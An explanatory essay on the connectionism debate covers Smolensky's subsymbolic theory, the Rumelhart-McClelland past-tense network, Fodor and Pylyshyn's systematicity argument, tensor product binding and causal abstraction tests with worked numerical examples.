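This rules out the compromise in which a network implements a symbolic program exactly. Smolensky grants that people can build such networks, but if minds worked that way, 8c would be false, which he says would be a real defeat for the research programme. He gives little weight to the fact that an ordinary computer can simulate any network. The symbols in that simulation stand for activations and weights, so it does not satisfy hypothesis 4b.

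Some of the three hypotheses could be true even if others are false. A transformer sends its vectors through a fixed series of layers, so a differential equation describes it only loosely, yet 8b and 8c could still be true of it. 8c is the hardest to test, because "generally" and "tractable" are imprecise. One exact account of one behaviour in terms of concepts wouldn't refute it, and a failure to find such accounts might only mean that researchers had not yet looked in the right way.

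### Coffee in a cup

If concepts are patterns, we should be able to find the pattern for one concept inside a larger one. In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from the representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky did this with an imaginary set of features, which he admits is crude.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
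|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee as found in a cup. If we started instead from a can of coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee, we would be left with a different pattern each time. A can of ground coffee, for example, presumably involves no hot liquid or porcelain.

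In the phrases "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", the word "coffee" is the same, and its context is the other words around it. In the network, the context changes the coffee pattern itself. The division into parts is also approximate, since a feature such as brown liquid touching porcelain belongs to the coffee and the cup jointly. Smolensky thinks the various coffee patterns have enough in common to affect later processing in similar ways, so their rough similarity serves the same purpose as exact sameness in a symbolic system.

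The argument depends on whether that similarity is enough, which an invented list of features cannot show. Smolensky was also developing a stricter way of combining vectors into structures, using tensor products. In his replies to commentators, he accepts that the features networks learn for themselves are usually much more obscure than the ones in this example.

### A network that seems to contain Ohm's law

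Smolensky's most detailed example is a network that he and Mary Riley built in 1984 to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit. The circuit has a battery and two resistors in series. Suppose someone asks what happens if the second resistance rises while the battery voltage and the first resistance stay the same. A person might reason that the total resistance goes up, so the current goes down, so the voltage across the first resistor goes down, so the voltage across the second must go up.

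The network has two sets of units. Feature units represent the state of the circuit, such as whether the current has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The other units, called knowledge atoms, each represent a combination of features that the laws of circuits permit. For example, Ohm's law permits "current up, resistance the same, voltage up" but not "current up, resistance the same, voltage down". Of the 27 possible combinations of changes in these three quantities, 13 are consistent with the law. The network represents the law only through the whole collection of atoms for permitted combinations, not in any single unit.

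Each atom has positive connections to the features that should be on in its combination and negative connections to those that should be off, and activity flows both ways. A question fixes some of the feature units. The rest keep updating, with a bias towards states of high "harmony", a number that measures how well the whole state fits the permitted combinations. If turning a unit on would raise harmony by G, the unit comes on with probability:

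1 / (1 + e^(−G/T))

T is a "temperature" that falls towards zero as the network runs. For G = 1, the probability is 0.62 when T is 2 and 0.99 when T is 0.2. The early updates are therefore quite random, and the late ones are almost certain.

Units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles. Smolensky calls each update a microdecision. Many microdecisions make up a macrodecision, in which part of the network settles on part of the answer, such as a fall in the current. The macrodecisions come in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program that derives new facts from known ones by applying rules.

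Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably always reaches the right answer, and its behaviour obeys Ohm's law exactly. Outside those conditions, Smolensky writes, it "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to". With too little time, it sometimes settles on a wrong answer. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many of the constraints as it can, whereas a system of strict logical rules could deduce anything from a contradiction. If the question contains too little information, the network settles on one of the states that fit.

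Someone who tested this network only on well-posed questions, and let it run for long enough, would have good reason to think that it stores the law explicitly. Testing it on contradictory questions, or with too little time, is a much better way to find out whether it does.

The example is limited evidence about minds or trained networks, though, because its designers put the laws of circuits into the weights by hand. It is also an odd illustration of a level below concepts, because its feature units stand for changes in current, voltage and resistance, which are concepts a physics student uses. The exact account of this network doesn't mention rules firing in sequence, but it is still largely about current and voltage.

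Another of Smolensky's examples fits hypothesis 8b better. He and his colleagues asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet, and set a network's weights from the statistics of their answers. When the researchers specified a ceiling and an oven, the network settled into a state that included a coffee cup but no fireplace. The network had no unit for "kitchen" or "bathroom". A typical bathroom was a peak of harmony, which means that its features fitted together better than those of similar combinations, such as a bathroom without a bathtub.

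### Past tenses without rules

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) presented a network that learned its weights. Its units stood for much finer-grained things than resistors or bathtubs. Thomas and McClelland (2007) treat it as one of three important early models that show what connectionist systems can do. The network had to take the sounds of a verb such as "walk" and produce the sounds of its past tense. Most English verbs add -ed, but many of the most common are irregular, like "go" and "went".

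The network represents a word as overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. Each unit stands for a triple of phonetic features, such as a front sound, then a rounded sound, then a back sound. Each of the 460 input units is connected to each of the 460 output units, and there are no hidden units. McConville and Thompson (2012), in *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'*, call the design "pretty radical" because it has no list of words and no rules.

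Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes they added 410 more, most of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. The network had learned the first ten well, but after the new verbs were added it began adding -ed to irregular verbs, and only later recovered. Children also go through a stage of saying "goed" after correctly saying "went".

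This is puzzling if a child has stored the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went", since learning other verbs shouldn't remove it. Smolensky argues that it is unsurprising in a network, where the same connections handle every verb. Weights that produce "went" when the network is trained on a few irregular verbs no longer do so once training on hundreds of regular verbs strengthens the tendency to add -ed. The network then needs new, strong connections that cancel the -ed for "go".

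By the end of training, the network got nearly all the features right for the verbs it had learned. For 86 rarer verbs it had not been trained on, it got 92% of the features right for regular verbs and 84% for irregular ones. Its accuracy on whole words was lower, because a few wrong features can make a whole word wrong. It failed to produce the correct past tense for about a third of the new regular verbs, and for "mail" it produced something like "membled".

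Rumelhart and McClelland had no quarrel with rules as a description of what speakers say. Their claim was that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, which had several parts:

- The network's only input is sound, so it must give the same past tense to "ring" and "wring", although English has "rang" and "wrung".
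- It could learn to form past tenses by reversing the order of the sounds about as easily as by keeping them in place, and no human language does this.
- Its childlike errors began when the researchers suddenly switched from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, and children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly at that age.
- It made mistakes on regular verbs that no speaker would make.

Some of these faults were specific to that network. Given information about meaning, for instance, a network can distinguish "ring" from "wring". *Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) discusses later simulations by Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, which used hidden units and avoided the sudden switch. Their networks still went through a period of errors on individual verbs. On unfamiliar verbs, a symbolic program at first did better than the networks, but an improved network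 later did better than the program.

McClelland and Patterson shifted the argument to how people use regular verbs. If speakers have a rule that applies uniformly to all verb stems, they should acquire it suddenly, and its use shouldn't depend on how a verb sounds or what it means. Networks should learn the pattern gradually and be sensitive to both sound and meaning. McClelland and Patterson report that the evidence favours networks on each point, though they are not neutral, since McClelland built the original model. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, find it unclear who won the argument but think the model's core ideas have spread through the study of language.

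The errors on new verbs matter more to Smolensky's theory than who won the debate. "Add -ed" describes the 1986 network only approximately. But if it describes how adult speakers handle new verbs almost exactly, the mismatch is a fault in the network, not a discovery about rules. The network's approximate fit to the rule supports hypothesis 8c only if people, or whatever else the network is supposed to model, depart from the rule in the same places.

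### Which of Marr's levels networks occupy

The psychologist Donald Broadbent had meanwhile argued that such models were irrelevant to psychology. Discussing an earlier network model of memory by McClelland and Rumelhart, he conceded that the brain probably stores memories in a distributed way. But he thought this was a fact about Marr's level of physical implementation, whereas psychological theories belong at Marr's computational level.

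Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, pointed out that Broadbent had omitted Marr's middle level, representation and algorithm, where they place their model and most other psychological theories. Two methods of sorting a list compute the same function but can take very different amounts of time, and psychologists care about such differences because their data are about speed, errors and difficulty. In John Morton's logogen model, for example, each word has a detector that gathers evidence for it. They therefore see a network as a competitor to theories like Morton's, rather than as a proposal about how to build his detectors out of neurons.

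Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that Broadbent and others were thinking of programming languages. A programmer writes in a high-level language such as Pascal, and a compiler translates the program into low-level assembly code. Because the two versions correspond exactly, someone who wants to understand the program can read the Pascal, which is easier, and ignore the assembly code. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the correspondence is exact only because the compiler produced the assembly code from the Pascal. Most possible assembly programs did not come from Pascal and may have no exact Pascal equivalent. No compiler produces a mind or a trained network, so neither is guaranteed to have an exact description in terms of words and concepts.

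Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison that Smolensky had suggested to them, between Newtonian mechanics and quantum field theory. Newton's laws predict the behaviour of ordinary objects extremely well and are much easier to use, but they fail in some situations, and physicists know which ones and why. Logogens might likewise be a convenient approximation. A theorist who takes them literally has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three, whereas a distributed network, Rumelhart and McClelland remarked, could easily have the equivalent of half a logogen.

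Smolensky later worked this up into a map of positions on how symbolic theories relate to networks. His own is the "limitivist" one.

| Position | Laws about concepts and symbols | Laws about units |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist | Folklore | Exact |
| Limitivist | Approximately correct | Exact |
| Revisionist | Exact, once revised | Exact for the part of the mind that is a network |
| Implementationalist | Exact | Exact, but irrelevant to the structure of thinking |

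He calls his position limitivist partly because Newtonian mechanics emerges from the deeper theory in a mathematical limit, roughly as masses become very large and speeds very small. He suggests that rule-like behaviour emerges in networks as the number of units and the processing time grow, and as the overlap between stored patterns shrinks to zero, so that the patterns stop interfering with each other. He thinks that the higher-level laws give genuine explanations, often the only ones available, in circumstances where the lower-level theory implies that they hold approximately.

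The comparison shows, as Smolensky intended, that there is a coherent position between implementing symbols and abolishing them, but it provides little evidence that the position is true. Physicists can say when Newton's laws will fail and by how much. Smolensky could do something similar for the circuit network because he had a theorem about it, but nobody had derived such limits for most trained networks.

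The comparison also doesn't quite fit Marr's scheme. In Marr's cash register example, the algorithm computes addition exactly. Smolensky says the scheme would have to allow for algorithms that only approximate their official function.

### Symbols and caloric

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, the philosopher Stich thinks that Smolensky's theory has more drastic consequences than Smolensky admits. He compares theories about mental symbols to the theory of caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier thought was responsible for heat. The caloric theory was sophisticated and made increasingly accurate predictions, and Sadi Carnot was still using it in the 1820s when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. Then the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, did better, and scientists concluded that the old theory was false and that caloric did not exist. Stich argues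 that if theories about mental symbols are likewise only rough approximations with a limited range, we should conclude that mental symbols do not exist.

A false theory can still be about real things, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Stich knows of no general test for deciding when a theory is so wrong that the things it posits don't exist, so he compares what the old and new theories posit. In symbolic theories, a symbol is a separate item that the system can add, remove or move around. When someone stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante, a symbolic model adds a negation to the stored sentence. When someone learns about echidnas, it adds a new symbol for them. Retraining a network makes small changes to weights everywhere, and Stich expects that afterwards there will usually be no identifiable group of units whose function is to refer to echidnas. He concludes that symbols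 are more like caloric, the heat fluid that turned out not to exist, than like planets, though he calls this a judgement call.

Smolensky replies that Stich draws a strange moral from the history of heat. Scientists abandoned the caloric fluid, but thermodynamics survived, and the kinetic theory explained why its laws hold. He expects symbols to lose their status as hard, stable objects in the same way. He defends the higher-level laws quite well but concedes much of Stich's point, because the question was whether caloric existed. Smolensky also accepts that if the lower-level theory is right, the higher-level one is, strictly speaking, wrong.

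Stich's conclusion also rests on a prediction about networks that now looks too strong. Researchers could identify a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and change it by itself, with a very specific effect. The direction may not be a symbol in the full sense, since the experiment didn't show that the model can move it in and out of sentence-like structures. But it is closer to referring to something than Stich expected any part of a network to be.

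Louise Antony and Joseph Levine raise a related dilemma in their commentary on Smolensky's article. If structured symbols help to explain what a network does, the network must be implementing a symbolic process. If they don't, a symbolic theory can be "approximately true" only in the sense that it gets the outputs roughly right, and its account of how the mind produces them is fantasy. Smolensky replies that this leaves out the middle case, in which the coffee patterns resemble each other closely enough for the resemblance to have real effects. This is a good answer in principle, but applying it to a particular network requires showing that the resemblance has those effects.

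### Whether the higher level is real

Bechtel, another commentator, was sympathetic to the theory but thought Smolensky had conflated two relations between levels. A higher-level description may be a more abstract description of the same thing, as a network model might be a simplified description of neurons, or it may describe a larger whole made of lower-level parts. Patterns of activity seem to be wholes made of units, and Bechtel held that wholes are as real as their parts. But if symbols and the operations on them are real, lower-level activity should produce them, and Bechtel read hypothesis 8c as denying that it can do so exactly. He therefore asked whether symbolic processes were real processes in nature at all.

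Smolensky called this a simple misunderstanding, because 8c applies only to intuition. He thinks networks can implement conscious rule-following. A network that handles language could store a rule as a pattern of activity, retrieve all of it when a situation matches part of it, carry out the instruction, and then retrieve the next rule. With practice, its weights would come to produce the answer directly, before the slower process of retrieving a rule could start. This accounts for the beginner who recites Ohm's law, but not for the status of concepts in the expert's intuition, which was the harder part of Bechtel's question.

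The philosopher Robert Van Gulick doubted that exactness should decide which laws matter. The laws relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are less exact than the laws governing its molecules, but they are often the ones worth knowing, particularly when they hold across many different arrangements of molecules. Smolensky agreed that researchers should ask where the most useful generalisations are, but insisted that they should also ask where the exact ones are, because the answer affects what they build. Researchers who expect exact symbolic laws will try to construct symbolic operations out of units, while those who don't will look for what a network does naturally in place of operations such as storing an item at a fixed address in memory.

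Bechtel suggested his own way to keep the higher level real. He thought 8c might be true of the theories of concepts available at the time, and that research on networks might lead to better ones. Those theories treat a concept as a fixed item that people store in memory and retrieve unchanged, but Lawrence Barsalou's experiments had already found that people's concepts vary. If concepts do vary, the changing coffee pattern would be a fairly accurate picture of a concept, and the mistake would be expecting it to stay the same.

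## The argument that thought requires symbols and operations on them

If the pattern for a concept changes whenever its context does, it becomes harder to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can apparently also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity. They made it the basis of the best-known argument that minds contain symbols and are not, at the level of thinking, connectionist networks.

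### Thoughts with parts

Both sides of this dispute agree that minds contain representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend the symbolic account, which they call Classical. In this account, the meaning of a complex representation depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. The parts can themselves be complex, so the rule that derives P from "P and Q" also derives "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)".

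Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines. The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The second is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines get from A&B to A. But the expression on the tape physically contains an "A", whereas the node has no meaningful parts. Its label is for human readers, and changing it would not affect how the network runs. The network's designer could also leave out the connection from "C&D" to "C" without disturbing anything else, while the tape machine handles both cases with one rule.

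A symbolic account requires explicit symbols but not stored rules, although people often assume it requires stored rules too. A designer can wire the rules into the machine instead. So the lack of a stored "add -ed" rule in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network does not by itself count against symbolic accounts. It matters more whether the network had a structured representation of the verb for some process to act on.

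### Why one thought comes with another

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate systematicity by contrasting a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. A tourist might learn the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do have gaps in their vocabulary. For example, someone can know the word "cat" but not "conifer".

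Grammar explains why "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are both sentences. "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the same explanation holds for thoughts. Anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other, because both consist of the same parts in different positions. They extend this to animals without language, and are willing to bet that any animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

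The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one expression to another. Knowing the usual meanings of the words in "kicked the bucket" is little help in understanding the idiom, because the words don't have those meanings there. This requirement conflicts with Smolensky's coffee example, where the pattern for coffee depended on what the coffee was in.

An older argument relied on the claim that people can, in principle, think an unlimited number of thoughts. Connectionists could deny this, as Rumelhart and McClelland did, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rest their case on systematicity, which is much harder to deny. They think systematicity is explained by thoughts sharing parts, and they write of other explanations that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". Their argument therefore depends on the lack of a rival explanation.

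### What "merely implementing" symbols means

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the resulting challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic system is not an alternative to the symbolic account.

A system can give the same answers as a symbolic system without implementing one. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, implementation requires a mapping from symbols to physical states in which each basic symbol has a physical counterpart. The relation between a complex expression and its parts must also have a physical counterpart, which must be the same, or work in the same way, at every level of complexity. If some physical relation joins the states for A and B into the state for "A&B", that relation must also join the states for "A&B" and C into the state for "(A&B)&C". Finally,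 these physical counterparts must cause the system's behaviour.

The physical counterparts of symbols need not look like writing. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the VAX, a common computer of the time. Symbols that are next to each other in an expression may be scattered across its memory. Its circuits also form a network of elements that pass on excitation and switch at thresholds, but it is still a conventional symbol-processing computer at the level where it processes representations.

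If a neural network implemented symbols in this sense, its weights and activations would explain how the symbolic program runs, as circuits explain how a program runs on a VAX computer, but the laws of thinking would be about the symbols. It would be literally true that the network stores a representation of John, puts it in a certain position and applies an operation to the result, so "mere" implementation would vindicate the symbolic description of the network's inside. "Mere" means only that the network would add nothing to the theory of thinking, just as chemistry adds nothing to it by explaining how neurons work.

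Fodor and Pylyshyn support this with a premise similar to Bechtel's. They say that higher levels of a system rarely resemble lower ones, and mention Lucretius, who thought that hooks and eyes hold atoms together. They conclude that the brain's network-like structure is poor evidence about reasoning. Bechtel used his version to argue that the parts of a mind probably don't manipulate symbols as people do. The premise can support both arguments because Fodor and Pylyshyn compare symbols with the neurons below them, while Bechtel compares symbols with the person above.

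Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, objects that the argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with a network that has one node per concept, then extend their conclusion, with very little further argument, to networks that spread each concept over many units. If the extension worked, it would apply to every network, including those that implement symbolic machines, but Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such networks are possible and have structured representations. Chalmers concludes that the extension fails as it stands. Other networks may also have structured representations, and the argument gives no reason to think that all of them implement symbolic systems.

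Chater and Oaksford (1990) argue in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that structure could not be what mainly divided the two sides, because several groups had already tried to build structured representations into networks.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a general way to represent structure in patterns of activity. He says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each filled by something. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved, and in "Mary loves John" they swap roles.

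Suppose a network represents each filler and each role by a vector of two numbers:

- John = (1, 2)
- Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8)
- loved = (0.8, −0.6)

The verb is the same in both sentences, so this example leaves it out. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) for both sentences, and the network could not tell who loves whom. Smolensky's method first binds each filler to its role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is called a tensor product, written ⊗, and here it is a table of four numbers. For John as lover, the top row is 1 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.8, and the bottom row is 2 × 0.6 and 2 × 0.8. Adding the tables for the two bindings gives the representation of the whole sentence:

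```
John ⊗ lover       Mary ⊗ loved       John loves Mary
[ 0.6   0.8 ]  +   [ 2.4  −1.8 ]  =   [ 3.0  −1.0 ]
[ 1.2   1.6 ]      [ 0.8  −0.6 ]      [ 2.0   1.0 ]

Mary ⊗ lover       John ⊗ loved       Mary loves John
[ 1.8   2.4 ]  +   [ 0.8  −0.6 ]  =   [ 2.6   1.8 ]
[ 0.6   0.8 ]      [ 1.6  −1.2 ]      [ 2.2  −0.4 ]
```

Each number in a table is the activation of one unit, so the same four units represent both sentences, and all four help represent each person.

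To find out who the lover is, the network multiplies the sentence's matrix by the lover vector. For "John loves Mary", this gives:

3.0 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × 0.8 = 1.0

2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0

The answer is (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying by the loved vector instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary. For "Mary loves John", the lover vector gives (3, 1) and the loved vector gives (1, 2).

The recovery is exact because of how the role vectors relate to each other. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For lover with itself it is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and for lover with loved it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. So multiplying by the lover vector keeps all of whatever is bound to lover and cancels whatever is bound to loved. In general, if a structure S is the sum of fillers fᵢ bound to roles rᵢ, then:

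S rⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ (rᵢ · rⱼ)

This equals fⱼ when the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If they are not at right angles, the result also includes part of the other fillers. With roles (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by the first role vector would return John's vector plus 0.6 times Mary's. Smolensky proves that exact recovery is still possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but the network then has to multiply by a specially calculated vector, in this case (1, −0.75), instead of the role vector.

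Two dimensions have room for only two such roles, but a network can hold more roles than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference. For randomly chosen role vectors, Smolensky calculates how many bindings a network can hold before the expected interference is as large as the right answer. This number grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, and is about 40 for 1,000 dimensions. The estimate is pessimistic because it ignores that errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

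Many earlier networks are special cases of this scheme. In the past-tense network, for instance, each sound is a filler and its neighbouring sounds define its role, although the designers discarded some of the units that a full tensor product would have.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised a cruder proposal, in which "John as lover" and "John as loved" are two separate basic features. Those features have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle", so the proposal does not explain why anyone who can represent one can also represent the other. The tensor product avoids this problem because it builds both from the same John vector.

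### Whether John is in the matrix

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) objects that operations can be sensitive to structure only if a representation contains explicit tokens of its parts, as Chalmers (1993) reports the argument in *Connectionism and compositionality*. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". But when the four units have activations 3.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.0, no units need have the activations 1 and 2. Fodor and McLaughlin call such constituents imaginary. On their argument, constituents that are not actually present cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain what the network does.

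The arithmetic lends this some support. The matrix for "John loves Mary" is also the sum of (3, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) and (−1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs. The four activations alone therefore don't determine that John and Mary are its parts. If John and Mary are its parts, that is because of how the rest of the network uses the matrix.

Smolensky's answer distinguishes two levels. In a 1992 paper, he described the same state as a pattern of activity at the lower level and a symbolic structure at the higher one. The higher-level description is useful for stating what the network represents and which function it computes. The causes are in the activations and weights, and they need not follow the steps of a symbolic program. In line with his subsymbolic theory, he doesn't want a network to process a sentence by applying rules one after another.

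The small example shows how this can work. Multiplying the matrix for "John loves Mary" on the right by a fixed matrix swaps the two people:

```
John loves Mary        swap             Mary loves John
[ 3.0  −1.0 ]   ×   [ 0.96   0.28 ]  =  [ 2.6   1.8 ]
[ 2.0   1.0 ]       [ 0.28  −0.96 ]     [ 2.2  −0.4 ]
```

The same swap matrix works for any two people, including ones the network has never represented before, because it exchanges the roles and leaves the fillers unchanged. So the operation is sensitive to structure in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn require, but the network never produces the vector for John.

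The claim that John causes nothing here also seems too strong. If Sue has a vector of her own, an experimenter can add (Sue − John) ⊗ lover to the four activations, which changes the recovered lover to Sue and leaves the recovered loved one exactly Mary. A component that one can replace separately, with a specific effect on later processing, makes a causal difference in the sense that matters for experiments. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the experimenter changed four activations, and that "the John component" just describes the change. But a programmer who changes a word in a VAX's memory is also changing voltages. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) maintained that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

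### Structure without concatenation

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality that help describe this disagreement. A system has concatenative compositionality if the representation of a whole literally contains the representations of its parts, as written sentences contain words. It has functional compositionality if there are general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts, whether or not the whole contains them.

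For example, suppose John is 1, loves is 2 and Mary is 3. A three-word sentence can be encoded by raising 2, 3 and 5 to the numbers for its first, second and third words and multiplying the results. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. None of the digits in 360 stands for Mary, but factorising the number recovers all three words in order. Tensor products are functionally compositional in the same way.

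Fodor and McLaughlin's objection could still apply to such a code if a network had to decode it before using it. Chalmers concedes that a network that always decoded a representation, rearranged the parts and encoded them again would essentially be implementing symbol processing. He therefore tested whether a network could learn to work on the encoded form directly.

His sentences were either active, like "John loves Michael", or passive, like "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 of each kind. A first network, of a type that Jordan Pollack had invented, learned to compress each sentence into the activations of 13 hidden units and to expand it again. In each step, it compressed three 13-number vectors from its 39 inputs into the hidden units and reproduced them at its 39 outputs. An active sentence took one step. A passive sentence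 took several, because the network first compressed "is loved" and "by John" into 13 numbers each, then combined the results with "Michael".

A second network, with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, learned to turn the compressed form of an active sentence into the compressed form of its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. When the first network expanded the results, all 50 were correct, and the reverse transformation, from passive to active, was equally accurate. Memorising the 75 training pairs would not have enabled the network to get the other 50 right.

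But the test is fairly easy. The first network had already learned to compress all 250 sentences, including the ones used in the test. The second network's training set included 75 of the 125 combinations, so each name had almost certainly appeared in both positions before the test. Chalmers himself says the experiment is not a realistic model of learning, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

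He describes the transformation as direct and holistic because the second network never uses the first one's procedure for expanding sentences. That description fits the design, but he doesn't report what the 13 hidden units learned to do. One combination of units might have represented the subject and another the object, which would be a kind of extraction. The experiment shows that a network can transform sentences without a separate decoding stage, but not whether its hidden layer extracts their parts.

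### From behaviour to operations

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated networks of this kind. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they say that connectionists must explain "how systematicity could be necessary", not just show that it is possible. Someone can wire a network to represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary", but they could equally well wire it to link "Mary loves John" with a representation of the last of the Mohicans.

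Chalmers replies that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. The relevant question is whether systematic networks would reliably develop under normal conditions, and he admits that connectionists could not yet answer it. Symbolic accounts don't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could put names for lovers and names for the loved in separate categories, with John only in the first, and its sentences would still have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because it assumes that the names in both positions belong to the same category.

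Neither side persuaded the other. The 1994 paper *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded in print that networks could explain systematicity without implementing symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn set a demanding standard for explaining behaviour. A theory of thinking, or of a language model that handles sentences about who did what to whom, has to explain why related abilities occur together. A table of separately stored answers could cover a whole group of related abilities, but if some entries were missing, the others would give no reason to expect the missing abilities. If a network trained on part of such a group handles the rest, that is good evidence that its internal states have some kind of reusable structure.

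It is much weaker evidence about the operations. Imagine two networks that use the vectors for John and Mary given above and turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". One recovers each person with the role vectors, holds the two results in separate groups of units, and binds them again in the opposite roles. The other multiplies once by the swap matrix. They give identical outputs for every pair of people, so no test of systematicity can distinguish them. But at one point in the first network, two units have the activations 1 and 2, and an experimenter who changes them then will change who is loved in the output, while the second network has no such units.

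## Testing whether a network contains variables and a symbolic algorithm

To tell apart two networks that give the same answers by different steps, a researcher must predict what should happen when their internal states are changed. Causal abstraction is a framework for making such predictions systematically. The researcher writes down a proposed algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable would have in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

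### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone suspects that it computes (a + b) + c. Written as a causal graph, this algorithm has arrows from a and b to an intermediate variable S, and from S and c to the output:

S = a + b

output = S + c

Suppose a group of units seems to hold S. The researcher runs the network on a base input of 2, 3 and 4, for which S is 5 and the answer is 9. They also run it on a source input of 6, 1 and 3, for which S is 7 and the answer is 10. Then they patch the group's activations from the source run into a new run on the base input, which is called an interchange intervention. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives 7 + 4 = 11, so the network should answer 11, which is wrong for both inputs.

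The numbers in this example give a different prediction for each sum that the group might carry:

| What the group of units carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9 |
| a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| c | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| a + c | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| The finished total | 10 |

One swap could produce the predicted output by chance, so researchers make many swaps with different pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The network matches the algorithm perfectly only if this accuracy is 1 for every variable in the algorithm, and for swaps of several variables at once.

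Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network has already added a and b. The group might just hold copies of both numbers, and the network might do all the adding later. Swapping the group's activations would then bring in 6 and 1, and the output would still be 6 + 1 + 4 = 11. The framework allows this because many states of the network can correspond to one value of a variable, so "6 and 1" and "5 and 2" both count as 7. Comparing the group's activations for 6 and 1 with those for 5 and 2 would settle the question, because they should be the same if the group holds only the sum.

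### Variables spread over several units

In the strictest version of the framework, each variable has its own non-overlapping set of units. Trained networks rarely work like this. Suppose two units have the activations S + c and S − c, and the output equals the first. The activations are 9 and 1 for the base input, and 10 and 4 for the source input. Replacing only S with its source value should change the output to 11. Replacing the first activation changes it to 10, and replacing the second has no effect, so neither unit passes the test for S.

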